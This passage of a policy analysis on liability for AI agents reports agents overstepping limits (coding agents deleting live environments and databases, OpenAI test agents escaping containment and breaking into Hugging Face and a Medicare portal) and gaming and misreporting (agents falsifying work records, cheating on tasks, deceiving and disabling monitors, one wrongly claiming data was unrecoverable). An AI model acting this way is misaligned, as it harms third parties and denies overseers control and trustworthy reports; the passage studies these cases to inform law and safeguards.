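Amazon had a similar argument with the *Financial Times* over an outage in December 2025. The newspaper reported that Amazon engineers had used the company's coding agent, Kiro, to make changes, and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter and reported that the outage mainly affected China.

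Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected one service, which shows customers their cloud costs, in one region, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, explains that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but here it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. Amazon made a similar argument about later outages on its shopping site, saying that only one involved AI tools and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have.

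The two accounts of the Kiro outage are compatible. Someone gave the agent too much access, and the agent chose a drastic way to do its job. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment, but an engineer asked to change a live service would rarely begin by deleting it. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the explanation about access, while the newspaper's sources were anonymous.

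When a failure in productivity software is attributed to "user error", the customer usually bears the loss. This attribution didn't affect who bore the loss at Amazon, which was both vendor and deployer, but it could for a company like PocketOS.

### How common are these incidents?

Nobody has a reliable rate for how often coding agents damage live systems. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells security software, and a count of incidents doesn't show how many tasks went well. The causes are often mundane. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault") that an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a production system for a test one in July 2026, and that backups restored only part of the lost data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due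 to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent's error in handling junctions, which are folders that point to other folders.

### Why laws about sensitive decisions don't apply

California's rules, Article 22 of the GDPR and Colorado's statute apply only to decisions about people, and none of these agents made one. A driver who arrived that Saturday may have gone without a car, but nobody had assessed the driver and refused. The records disappeared because an agent was trying to fix a login problem. Colorado's statute also doesn't list car rental.

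Coding agents with access to live systems aren't high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so the Act doesn't require vendors to test them, build in human oversight or report it as a serious incident when an agent deletes live data. The Act would class an agent as high-risk for ranking three applicants for a Saturday job at a rental firm, but not for erasing the bookings of every rental firm in the country.

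### What vendors owe

#### Contracts

Most of a vendor's obligations to a business customer come from their contract. Under standard software terms, the product is usually supplied "as is", which means the vendor doesn't promise it will work correctly. The terms often also exclude liability for lost data and lost profits, and cap any remaining liability at the fees the customer paid over a period such as six or twelve months. Doctronic's terms had a cap of this kind.

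Suppose a small company pays $40 a month for a coding agent, under a contract that caps the vendor's liability at twelve months of fees. The company can recover at most $480, even if the agent deletes three months of bookings. British courts can strike out unreasonable exclusions in a vendor's standard terms, and some American courts won't enforce a cap in cases of gross negligence. But a customer has to sue to find out whether the cap holds, and a small company can rarely afford to.

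A vendor's advertising may expose it to more liability than its contract does. A vendor that promises guardrails against destructive commands could face a misrepresentation claim if they don't work, though many vendors also try to exclude reliance on such promises in their contracts.

#### Transparency

The AI Act's transparency rules require vendors to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it's obvious. The requirement adds little for a programmer who has opened a coding agent, but it matters more if the agent answers customers' bug reports.

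#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including software, whether or not they make sensitive decisions. But it normally covers only software that customers download, install or otherwise run on their own side, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which summarises guidance that the European Commission adopted in July. A desktop editor with a built-in agent is probably covered, along with any remote processing that the vendor is responsible for and the editor needs in order to work. An agent that runs entirely in a browser can delete the same database but probably isn't covered.

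Most of the duties start on 11 December 2027. Vendors will have to assess security risks, test their products regularly and fix vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years. They can't use their own costs or commercial strategy to decide which risks are acceptable. According to Orrick, if no available measure deals with a risk adequately, the vendor may have to change what the product does or what it's for. This could be difficult for vendors of coding agents, who don't yet have a reliable defence against instructions hidden in the files an agent reads.

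Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required vendors to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. Jones Day (2026) notes that this duty covers products already on the market. The duty fits attacks better than accidents, but the Act defines a severe incident partly by its effect on a product's ability to protect the availability and integrity of important data, so a vendor couldn't safely assume that an accidental deletion doesn't count.

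#### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is a bigger change because it gives injured people a claim that vendors can't exclude by contract. Each member state has to pass national laws applying it to products released after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product whether people install it or use it online, so it covers agents that run in a browser.

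The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, meaning that it didn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the vendor was careless. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Vendors remain responsible for defects they introduce through updates, and a model developer may be liable as the maker of a component.

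However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, property damage or loss of data. It excludes purely financial losses and data used for professional purposes, so PocketOS could not have claimed for its database.

A home user might have a stronger claim. Crane mentions someone who reportedly asked Cursor to find duplicate articles and lost a dissertation, applications and personal files. Under the new rules, such a person could claim the cost of restoring the private data, unless they could restore it from a backup for free.

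### What deployers have to do

No law deals specifically with how companies supervise coding agents, but general data protection law imposes some relevant duties. Under the GDPR, a company must protect personal data with appropriate security, which includes being able to restore it promptly after an incident. Accidentally destroying personal data is a breach even if nobody stole it. A European company in PocketOS's position would usually have 72 hours to report the breach to the regulator, unless the loss was unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The company might also have to compensate people harmed by poor security.

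Beyond that, deployers mostly have to rely on good engineering. A company can give each agent a key for one task and one environment, make the key expire quickly, and keep other keys out of files the agent can read. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree on much else, but both want keys that match the task. They also want the limits enforced outside the model, as Nannini and colleagues argued for high-risk agents.

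Backups need their own credentials and a separate location, because a copy that can be deleted with the same key as the live data offers little protection. Someone also has to practise restoring them. Lemkin's data was recoverable, but Lemkin at first believed the agent's statement that it wasn't.

Human review is useful for changes to live systems, and Amazon made it mandatory for production access after the Kiro outage. Railway lets customers see a list of proposed changes before any of them take effect, but reviewers may approve changes without checking them properly. Railway also waits 48 hours before making any deletion final, so a mistaken deletion can be reversed even if nobody notices it right away. The delay doesn't protect against other harms, such as an agent publishing a customer list.

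### What vendors disclose about safety

A careful deployer would want to know how an agent behaves before giving it access to anything important. The best survey of what vendors publish about their agents is the AI Agent Index, whose latest edition describes 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues chose widely used or commercially important agents that can do general-purpose work. They left out narrow coding tools such as GitHub Copilot but included Claude Code because it can do other tasks by writing code.

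| What the public documents show | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No results from the company's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A sandbox or similar isolation from other systems | 9 |
| No guardrails against harmful actions | 9 |

These counts measure disclosure, so a company may have tested its agent without publishing the results. The researchers didn't test any of the agents themselves. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies sent substantive comments.

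According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the four agents with published safety evaluations of their own are all among the 13 with the highest levels of autonomy. Two of the four, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, are coding tools. Claude Code was also the only product with information in all eight safety categories that Staufer and colleagues examined.

Good disclosure by a large developer helps less when another company builds on its model. PocketOS used Anthropic's model inside Cursor's editor, where the agent had access to a Railway key that none of the companies had planned for it to use. An evaluation of Claude Code wouldn't have tested that combination. A deployer can test its own combination on a copy of its systems, but only if it knows which keys the agent can find.

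### Are contracts and good engineering enough?

The case for leaving coding agents in the productivity class is fairly strong. The buyers are mostly businesses that choose the product, control its access and can keep backups. Replit and Railway had good commercial reasons to fix their products quickly, and did so without a regulator's order. In both cases the customer got the data back. A heavier class for every agent that can delete files would cover nearly all coding agents, including those used only for a student's homework.

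A conformity assessment might not have prevented the PocketOS deletion either, because Railway was not the agent's vendor. Railway's delay on deletions would stop the same accident whether the command came from Cursor, a rival agent or a human engineer. That delay is the simplest remedy, but a law that regulates only AI systems would not cover Railway.

The case is weaker where it assumes that buyers understand the risk. Replit attracts people because they don't need to know how to program to use it. Abdelwahab writes that many of Railway's customers now arrive through an agent and have a much wider range of experience than the platform was designed for. Customers who don't know what an access token is can't sensibly restrict one, and most vendors publish too little for even an expert to compare their products. When an inexperienced customer makes a mistake, liability caps leave the vendor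 with little of the cost.

Restoring lost data also doesn't undo all the harm. Railway restored PocketOS's database, but too late for the people waiting at rental desks that Saturday. Neither they nor the rental firms had a contract with Cursor, Anthropic or Railway.

| Who loses out in a similar case in the EU | Contract claim | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| **The software company that used the agent** | Against the agent's vendor and the host, up to any cap | None, because it is a business |
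| **A rental firm that lost its bookings** | Against the software company, up to any cap | None, because it is a business |
| **A driver who found no car** | Against the rental firm | None for the cost of a taxi or a missed trip |
| **A home user whose agent deleted family photos** | Against the agent's vendor, with help from consumer law | Yes, if the agent was defective and restoring the photos costs money |

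Each contract passes the loss to the next party in the chain, and the loss may end up with a small company that can't pay. A rental firm could ask PocketOS about its backups before signing, but it would have had no reason to ask about a token for managing web addresses. Parties outside the chain, such as the companies whose systems were broken into by test agents in 2026, are even worse off because they never had a contract to negotiate.

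These third-party losses justify some duties that a customer can't sign away, but not necessarily the whole high-risk regime. CV ranking needs bias checks, but those wouldn't help prevent or reverse a database deletion. A coding agent mainly needs restricted keys and a way to undo its actions, and Singapore's framework already grades actions partly by whether they are reversible. Railway added its delay within days, so at least some of this protection seems a small burden compared with a weekend of lost bookings.

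## The 2026 break-ins by test agents and California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had entered a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Unlike PocketOS, which chose the coding agent that deleted its database and could have limited its access, Hugging Face had no say over the agents that broke in. Most laws on AI agents start to apply when somebody sells a product or uses one to make a decision, and neither had happened in these incidents.

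### What happened at Hugging Face

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On 8 July OpenAI started a test of its models' hacking skills, with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the outside world. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

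About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July and wound down the next day, when many of the agents' runs ended. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. METR found small false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Even at this low rate, they are another reason not to rely on an agent's own records alone.

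METR's evidence is good on the agents' behaviour but weaker on OpenAI's. Three investigators spent six days at the company and had to read much of the material using AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation didn't cover how OpenAI handled the incident or what it planned to fix. METR also wasn't asked whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack, which a court would want to know.

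### The Medicare portal

The Australian government learned of the June breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government has since been planning tougher AI rules.

The delay may matter more than the breach. A health agency can't check what an intruder read, fix the vulnerability or warn patients if it doesn't know about the break-in. The effects here were minor, but nobody in the government could have known that in June.

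### Why neither class fits

The productivity class is based on a contract between a vendor and a customer. Hugging Face had not bought these agents, and OpenAI was the model developer, the vendor and the only user.

The agents don't fit the critical class either. They had no intended purpose in the EU's sense, because OpenAI was not offering them to anyone. Like the coding agents that deleted databases, they made no decision about a person, so the laws on automated decisions don't apply. The EU's AI Act also generally excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market. That exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but such testing means a planned trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its agents inside.

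Hacking agents would count as dangerous under a test based on how far an agent's actions reach and how easily they can be undone. But someone would have to apply that test to the laboratory, and laws that classify products provide no obvious point for doing so.

### Duties on model developers

A few newer rules regulate the companies that train the most powerful models, whatever anyone later builds with them.

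#### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- cover the risks of using its models internally, including a model getting around human oversight;
- report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days;
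- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 applies to unreleased models, but its thresholds are high. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. There are no reports that anyone was hurt at Hugging Face or Medicare.

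Another kind of reportable incident is a closer match. In it, a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and it must show materially increased catastrophic risk. The July test was designed to measure hacking, and the agents' falsified records look like deception. The wording allows OpenAI to argue that cheating on a test is far from a catastrophe, and the state to answer that hundreds of agents coordinating a real attack is the warning sign legislators had in mind.

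#### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate and secure them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, details these duties. It lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks developers must assess, and gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

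These rules suit the July attack better than the high-risk list does, but it is similarly unclear whether they cover unreleased models. The Act's exclusion for testing before release suggests they don't, while its preamble suggests they do, because it expects developers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. The exclusion is a weaker argument for any model in the test that OpenAI had already released or was about to release. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers only on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack.

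#### Nobody has to tell the victim

| Rule | Who reports | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | The developer, after a critical safety incident | California's emergency services office |
| **EU model rules** | The developer, after a serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators |
| **Australian data breach law** | The organisation that holds the personal data | The privacy regulator and the people affected |

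None of these rules clearly required OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the breach. Under the first two, reports go to a regulator, which may be on a different continent from the victim. Data breach laws put the duty to report on the organisation that was broken into, on the assumption that the intruder is a criminal who won't report anything. They weren't written for a well-known company that finds, in its own records, that its software has broken into a government database.

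### Negligence and hacking laws

A victim could sue for negligence without classifying the agent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused it a loss that the law compensates.

Causation, often the hardest part of a case about AI, looks fairly easy to prove here because OpenAI ran both the models and the test environment. Compensation could be harder to win. American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial harm in negligence cases, and much of the cost of a break-in is staff time spent investigating it and repairing the damage. The EU's revised product liability rules wouldn't help, since businesses can't claim under them.

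Hacking laws seem to fit better because they prohibit breaking into another company's computers, but the main American offences require someone to have accessed the computer intentionally or knowingly. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to attack, and an agent isn't an employee whose intentions the law attributes to the company. A prosecutor could try to show that OpenAI knew its agents were escaping and carried on, but that would be closer to recklessness than to an intention to enter Hugging Face's systems.

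If a person at OpenAI had ordered this attack, it would probably have been a crime. Because hundreds of agents launched it without being told to, the victim may have only an ordinary civil claim.

### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two old and very general laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

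#### Unsafe testing

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It applies to any business, so the state doesn't have to show that an AI agent belongs to a particular class.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave destructively, but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In the weeks before the attack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the filing, Bonta also accuses the company of not doing the continuous monitoring it had promised in its Preparedness Framework.

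If that framework is part of what OpenAI published under SB 53, breaking the promise could also violate that law. The state could then cite the violation as an "unlawful" practice, because California courts let plaintiffs base such claims on violations of other laws.

A developer that wants to know how dangerous a model could be has to test it without safeguards, since an attacker may find a way around them. SB 53 and the EU's code both depend on such tests. This weakens one of Bonta's allegations, that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its experimental models. The better complaint is that OpenAI removed the safeguards inside the model without making sure that the test environment would contain it.

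#### Misleading the public

The same law covers deceptive statements. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta replied that OpenAI's models "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems monitoring them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

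This may be the easiest claim to prove. The state doesn't need to show that anyone lost money by believing OpenAI, only that the public was likely to be deceived. It can compare what the company said about its monitoring with what the monitoring did. General statements about safety would be harder to prove false than a specific promise of continuous oversight.

#### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is something that harms or interferes with a whole community, such as a polluted river. California had already stretched this idea in 2017, when an appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous.

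Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. One attack on one company wouldn't normally be a public nuisance, so the state has to rely on the risk of further attacks. Its best evidence is OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. But it is unclear how serious most of those cases were, and a list of minor escapes would be much less persuasive than a few attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

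#### What the state wants

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from them and pay civil penalties. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state is also seeking damages, but the complaint's title page doesn't list them. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own case for damages.

Headwaters Wire puts the penalties at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI Group and the foundation behind it. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions the agents allegedly took in the attack, the total would be $88 million. Judges have a lot of discretion over how to count violations. The order to change its practices could well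 cost OpenAI more than the penalties.

### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for detecting agents that depart from their instructions.

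Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups had finished a complaint against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, also under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at several companies, including a false report that an Anthropic model allegedly sent to the Philadelphia police. The groups' case may be harder to bring than the attorney general's because private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property.

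Pointing to what other companies do is weaker as a legal defence, because common practice is evidence of what is reasonable but doesn't settle the matter. In 1932, an American court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios, even though most of the industry didn't either, on the grounds that a whole industry can be careless.

The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively and will continue to. Both could be partly right, since OpenAI let METR read more than a thousand transcripts but apparently gave the state much less.

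Bonta's case also relies on OpenAI's own publications, including its October report that agents had disabled some of its monitoring. If disclosure mainly leads to lawsuits, companies will disclose less. METR's investigators admit they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in. Requiring disclosure would address this problem better than not suing companies that disclose voluntarily.

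No court had ruled on the claims by early December, and OpenAI does not appear to have filed a formal response. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports only that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November. Other authorities are still asking questions. Fifteen states have demanded information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena in August, and the UK's Information Commission has made enquiries into the testing of agents.

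### AB 316 and the autonomy defence

OpenAI first described the attack as something its AI did on its own. Bonta told reporters that he rejects passing "the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). A version of that view was already law in California, where AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

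The statute explicitly covers developers and doesn't require a sale, so it fits the July attack. But it only removes one defense and doesn't create a new claim, so a plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

OpenAI can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the agents did it, but it can still make the similar-sounding argument that no reasonable developer would have expected them to do this. The July attack makes that second argument harder for every developer from now on, because everyone has seen it happen.

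AB 316 may also matter less in Bonta's suit than in a private one. The law refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the plaintiff here is the people of California, who mostly complain of being misled and put at risk. A California suit by Hugging Face would fit that wording much better.

### Is existing law enough?

*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that American law needs adjustment but not an overhaul, because today's agents are more like ordinary products than people assume. It argues that negligence and product liability can push developers to take care, since developers choose the training and safeguards and can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. It also holds that users should be responsible for risks they knowingly took.

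Industry groups often make a broader version of the argument. British banks, for example, warned against writing new rules too early. The AI developers are less consistent. OpenAI says it wants strong safety standards for the whole industry, and Barmann notes that OpenAI and Anthropic support a comprehensive federal bill that Congress has not passed.

On the other side, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

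The July attack supports Herbosch on one important point, because California needed no new law to sue and did so within about four months. The party that could have prevented the harm is also easy to identify, since OpenAI was the developer, vendor and customer. In many cases about agents, these are separate parties that can blame each other.

Much of the rest of Herbosch's argument doesn't apply to these break-ins. American product liability mainly concerns products that a company sells or distributes, and OpenAI was testing these agents. A duty to warn users about risks doesn't help Hugging Face, which wasn't a user. That leaves negligence, which Herbosch concedes is difficult to prove when the developer has most of the information. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but the messages that explain why were on OpenAI's computers.

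Negligence may also give developers too little reason to be careful. Herbosch refers to a traditional test, under which a company is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm:

*B < P × L*

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose better monitoring costs $3 million a year and would prevent a 20% chance of an escape. If the likely victim would spend $1 million on repairs, the expected loss is $200,000, and a developer that skips the monitoring isn't careless by this test. If the agents might instead shut down a group of hospitals at a cost of $100 million, the expected loss is $20 million, and skipping the monitoring is careless.

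Nobody knows the right numbers for an experimental model, and a developer has an incentive to assume the first case. It may also expect to pay less than *L*, because some victims can't recover financial losses and others never find out who broke in. The threat of a lawsuit therefore seems too weak on its own, though a large award against one developer could change what others expect.

The Medicare breach is stronger evidence for Rossini's side. Victims can use liability law only once they know they have a claim. The Australian government didn't know that it had one during the summer, so better negligence rules would not have helped it.

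Creating a new class of product wouldn't have helped either, because the break-ins didn't involve a product. The most useful change would be narrower. Legislators could extend SB 53's reporting duty to any case in which a developer's agent enters an outside system without permission, and require the developer to tell the system's owner within a few days. Sending a short notice to one website owner takes little effort, though developers might object that the rule would produce too many reports about trivial events, such as an agent getting past a paywall. The owner is also usually in a better position than the developer to judge whether an event was trivial.

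## Singapore's framework: controls set by the action, not the product

The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, bases controls on what an agent can do. For example, an organisation can let an agent read files freely, make it ask before paying anyone and block it from deleting anything. Laws that classify products, by contrast, did not fit the July break-ins, because OpenAI was not selling the agents involved.

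Singapore launched the framework at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by its digital ministry, MDDI. IMDA published a new version in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, and Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* places it among the country's non-binding guides to best practice. Companies must still obey ordinary law on matters such as personal data.

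### One agent, several rules

IMDA separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how often a person steps in. An agent that can only read files may work all night without supervision, while one that can deploy code may have to stop at every step.

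The retailer's office assistant, which ranks CVs and pays refunds, shows how this differs from the EU's approach. Under the AI Act, CV ranking makes the whole assistant high-risk, but a separate refund agent would not be high-risk however much it paid out. A retailer that followed IMDA's approach would go through the assistant's actions one at a time:

| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Possible rule |
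|---|---|---|
| **Read an order** | Nothing has changed, though the data could leak | Allow |
| **Draft a reply** | Yes | Allow |
| **Reject a job applicant** | Partly, if the job is still open | A recruiter decides |
| **Pay a refund** | Rarely, once the customer has the money | Ask a person above a set amount |
| **Delete order records** | Only from a backup | Block |

IMDA doesn't prescribe this list. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments, and leaves the details to each organisation.

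Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, used this method when it replaced its IT helpdesk system with an agent. It scored each type of request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo the mistake, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and releases to live systems.

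Tencent sets similar rules for its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent can read files without asking, but it needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires when the session ends. Approval for a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the computer, is permanent for that project or command. That seems lenient, since a shell command can delete files. CodeBuddy partly compensates by asking again when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has approved a similar one.

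### The four parts of the framework

#### Limiting risk in advance

IMDA wants organisations to decide whether a task suits an agent before they build or buy one. Some factors affect how much harm a mistake would do, including access to sensitive data and whether anyone can reverse the action. Others affect how likely a mistake is, such as the task's complexity and exposure to untrusted websites.

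The organisation should then give the agent only the tools and data it needs. Each agent should have its own identity, so that anyone reading the logs can tell its actions from those of the person it works for, and users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This part of the framework is meant to prevent excess access like that at PocketOS, where a key the company had created for managing web addresses could also delete the production database.

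#### Human responsibility

The organisation and its people remain accountable for what the agent does. IMDA suggests that leaders decide which uses to permit, product teams test and monitor the agent, security staff look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report faults. At the accounting firm PwC Singapore, for example, a "use case owner" is accountable for the responsible use of an agent that drafts reports.

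IMDA allows an organisation to link an agent to a department instead of a person. If something goes wrong, the department may have to work out who should have been monitoring the agent. Britain's regime for senior managers at banks is stricter, because a particular individual answers to the regulator.

#### Technical controls

Like Nannini and colleagues, IMDA prefers limits enforced outside the model over written instructions. The payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company, works this way. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits.

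Organisations should test whole workflows, repeatedly and with varied data, because an agent can reach a correct final answer through improper steps. In one government trial, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details the application did not need. Its logs showed that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had received. After release, organisations should expand access gradually, keep monitoring the agent and review it again when a model or tool changes.

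#### User duties

Users should know what the agent can do, what data it can access and whom to contact if it fails. Employees who supervise agents also need training in common failures, and enough practice to do the work themselves if the agent breaks down.

Singapore's cyber and digital agencies warned in November 2026 that people who use personal AI agents remain responsible for how they use them and may be liable for what the agents do, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act*.

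#### What it means for vendors

IMDA wrote the framework mainly for deployers, so vendors feel most of the pressure through their customers. A deployer should ask the vendor what the agent can do, how it handles data, and whether it offers narrow access keys and logs of every tool call. If the answers are poor, the deployer should choose another product or give this one less to do. For instance, when an agent is built into third-party software, the drug company MSD confines it to that software by default.

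A small shop usually can't insist on answers from a vendor the way a multinational can, but it can still restrict the agent's access if the vendor has built in a way to do so. The EU's high-risk rules help the shop more because they require the vendor to supply instructions and build in human oversight, whoever the customer is.

Singapore may yet add binding rules. In October the government said that existing guidelines apply to agents but that it was reviewing its safeguards (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that the government is considering stronger protection for the riskiest uses. In November a minister told Parliament that work on safeguards and standards was continuing (AsiaOne, 2026, *Who answers for AI agents?*).

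### Three ways to grade an agent

An organisation that sets controls by risk needs some way to measure risk. Researchers have proposed several, and they measure different things.

#### Levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role left to its user:

| Level | User's role | How an invoice agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Operator | The user does the work and asks the agent for help. |
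| **2** | Collaborator | They divide the invoices, and the user can take over at any time. |
| **3** | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and advice. |
| **4** | Approver | The agent asks only when it needs permission, such as for a large payment. |
| **5** | Observer | The agent pays the invoices and the user watches. |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent can still work at level 1. They also separate autonomy from the power to act. An agent that runs calculations in the background all day has a lot of autonomy but can do little harm if a calculator is its only tool. The level alone is therefore not enough to judge how dangerous an agent is.

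The labels are also easy to confuse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of published definitions and scales, includes one scale that calls the AI the "consultant" at level 2. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant, at level 3. A buyer who sees only "level 3" on a product page would need to know which scale the vendor used.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is closer to Singapore's approach because it defines autonomy separately from permission for an action. At its level A2, an agent needs approval for every consequential action, while at A3 it can take such actions alone within set limits.

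#### Sliding dimensions

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, argue that fixed classes go out of date as people change how they use a system. They propose tracking over time who makes the decision, how independently the system works and who is accountable for the result.

A hospital might introduce a diagnostic tool as an adviser. If, two years later, doctors almost never overrule it, the tool is in effect making decisions, although nobody has changed the software or its label. Engin and Hand would monitor that shift and strengthen oversight when it crosses a threshold. One threshold is when people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples.

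Engin and Hand would keep categories. Doctors, for example, measure height and weight on continuous scales but still use a cut-off, which they can revise, to decide who counts as overweight. In law this is harder, because a vendor needs to know its duties before it builds the product. Engin and Hand accept that rules that change too quickly would cause confusion, so they want thresholds to move only in response to substantial changes. Their approach seems better suited to a hospital's own monitoring than to deciding who needs a licence.

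#### A score out of three

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, offer the most concrete method. The user scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. The last column below gives their own illustrative scores for a typical agent that handles purchases and payments:

| Dimension | Scores 1 | Scores 3 | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
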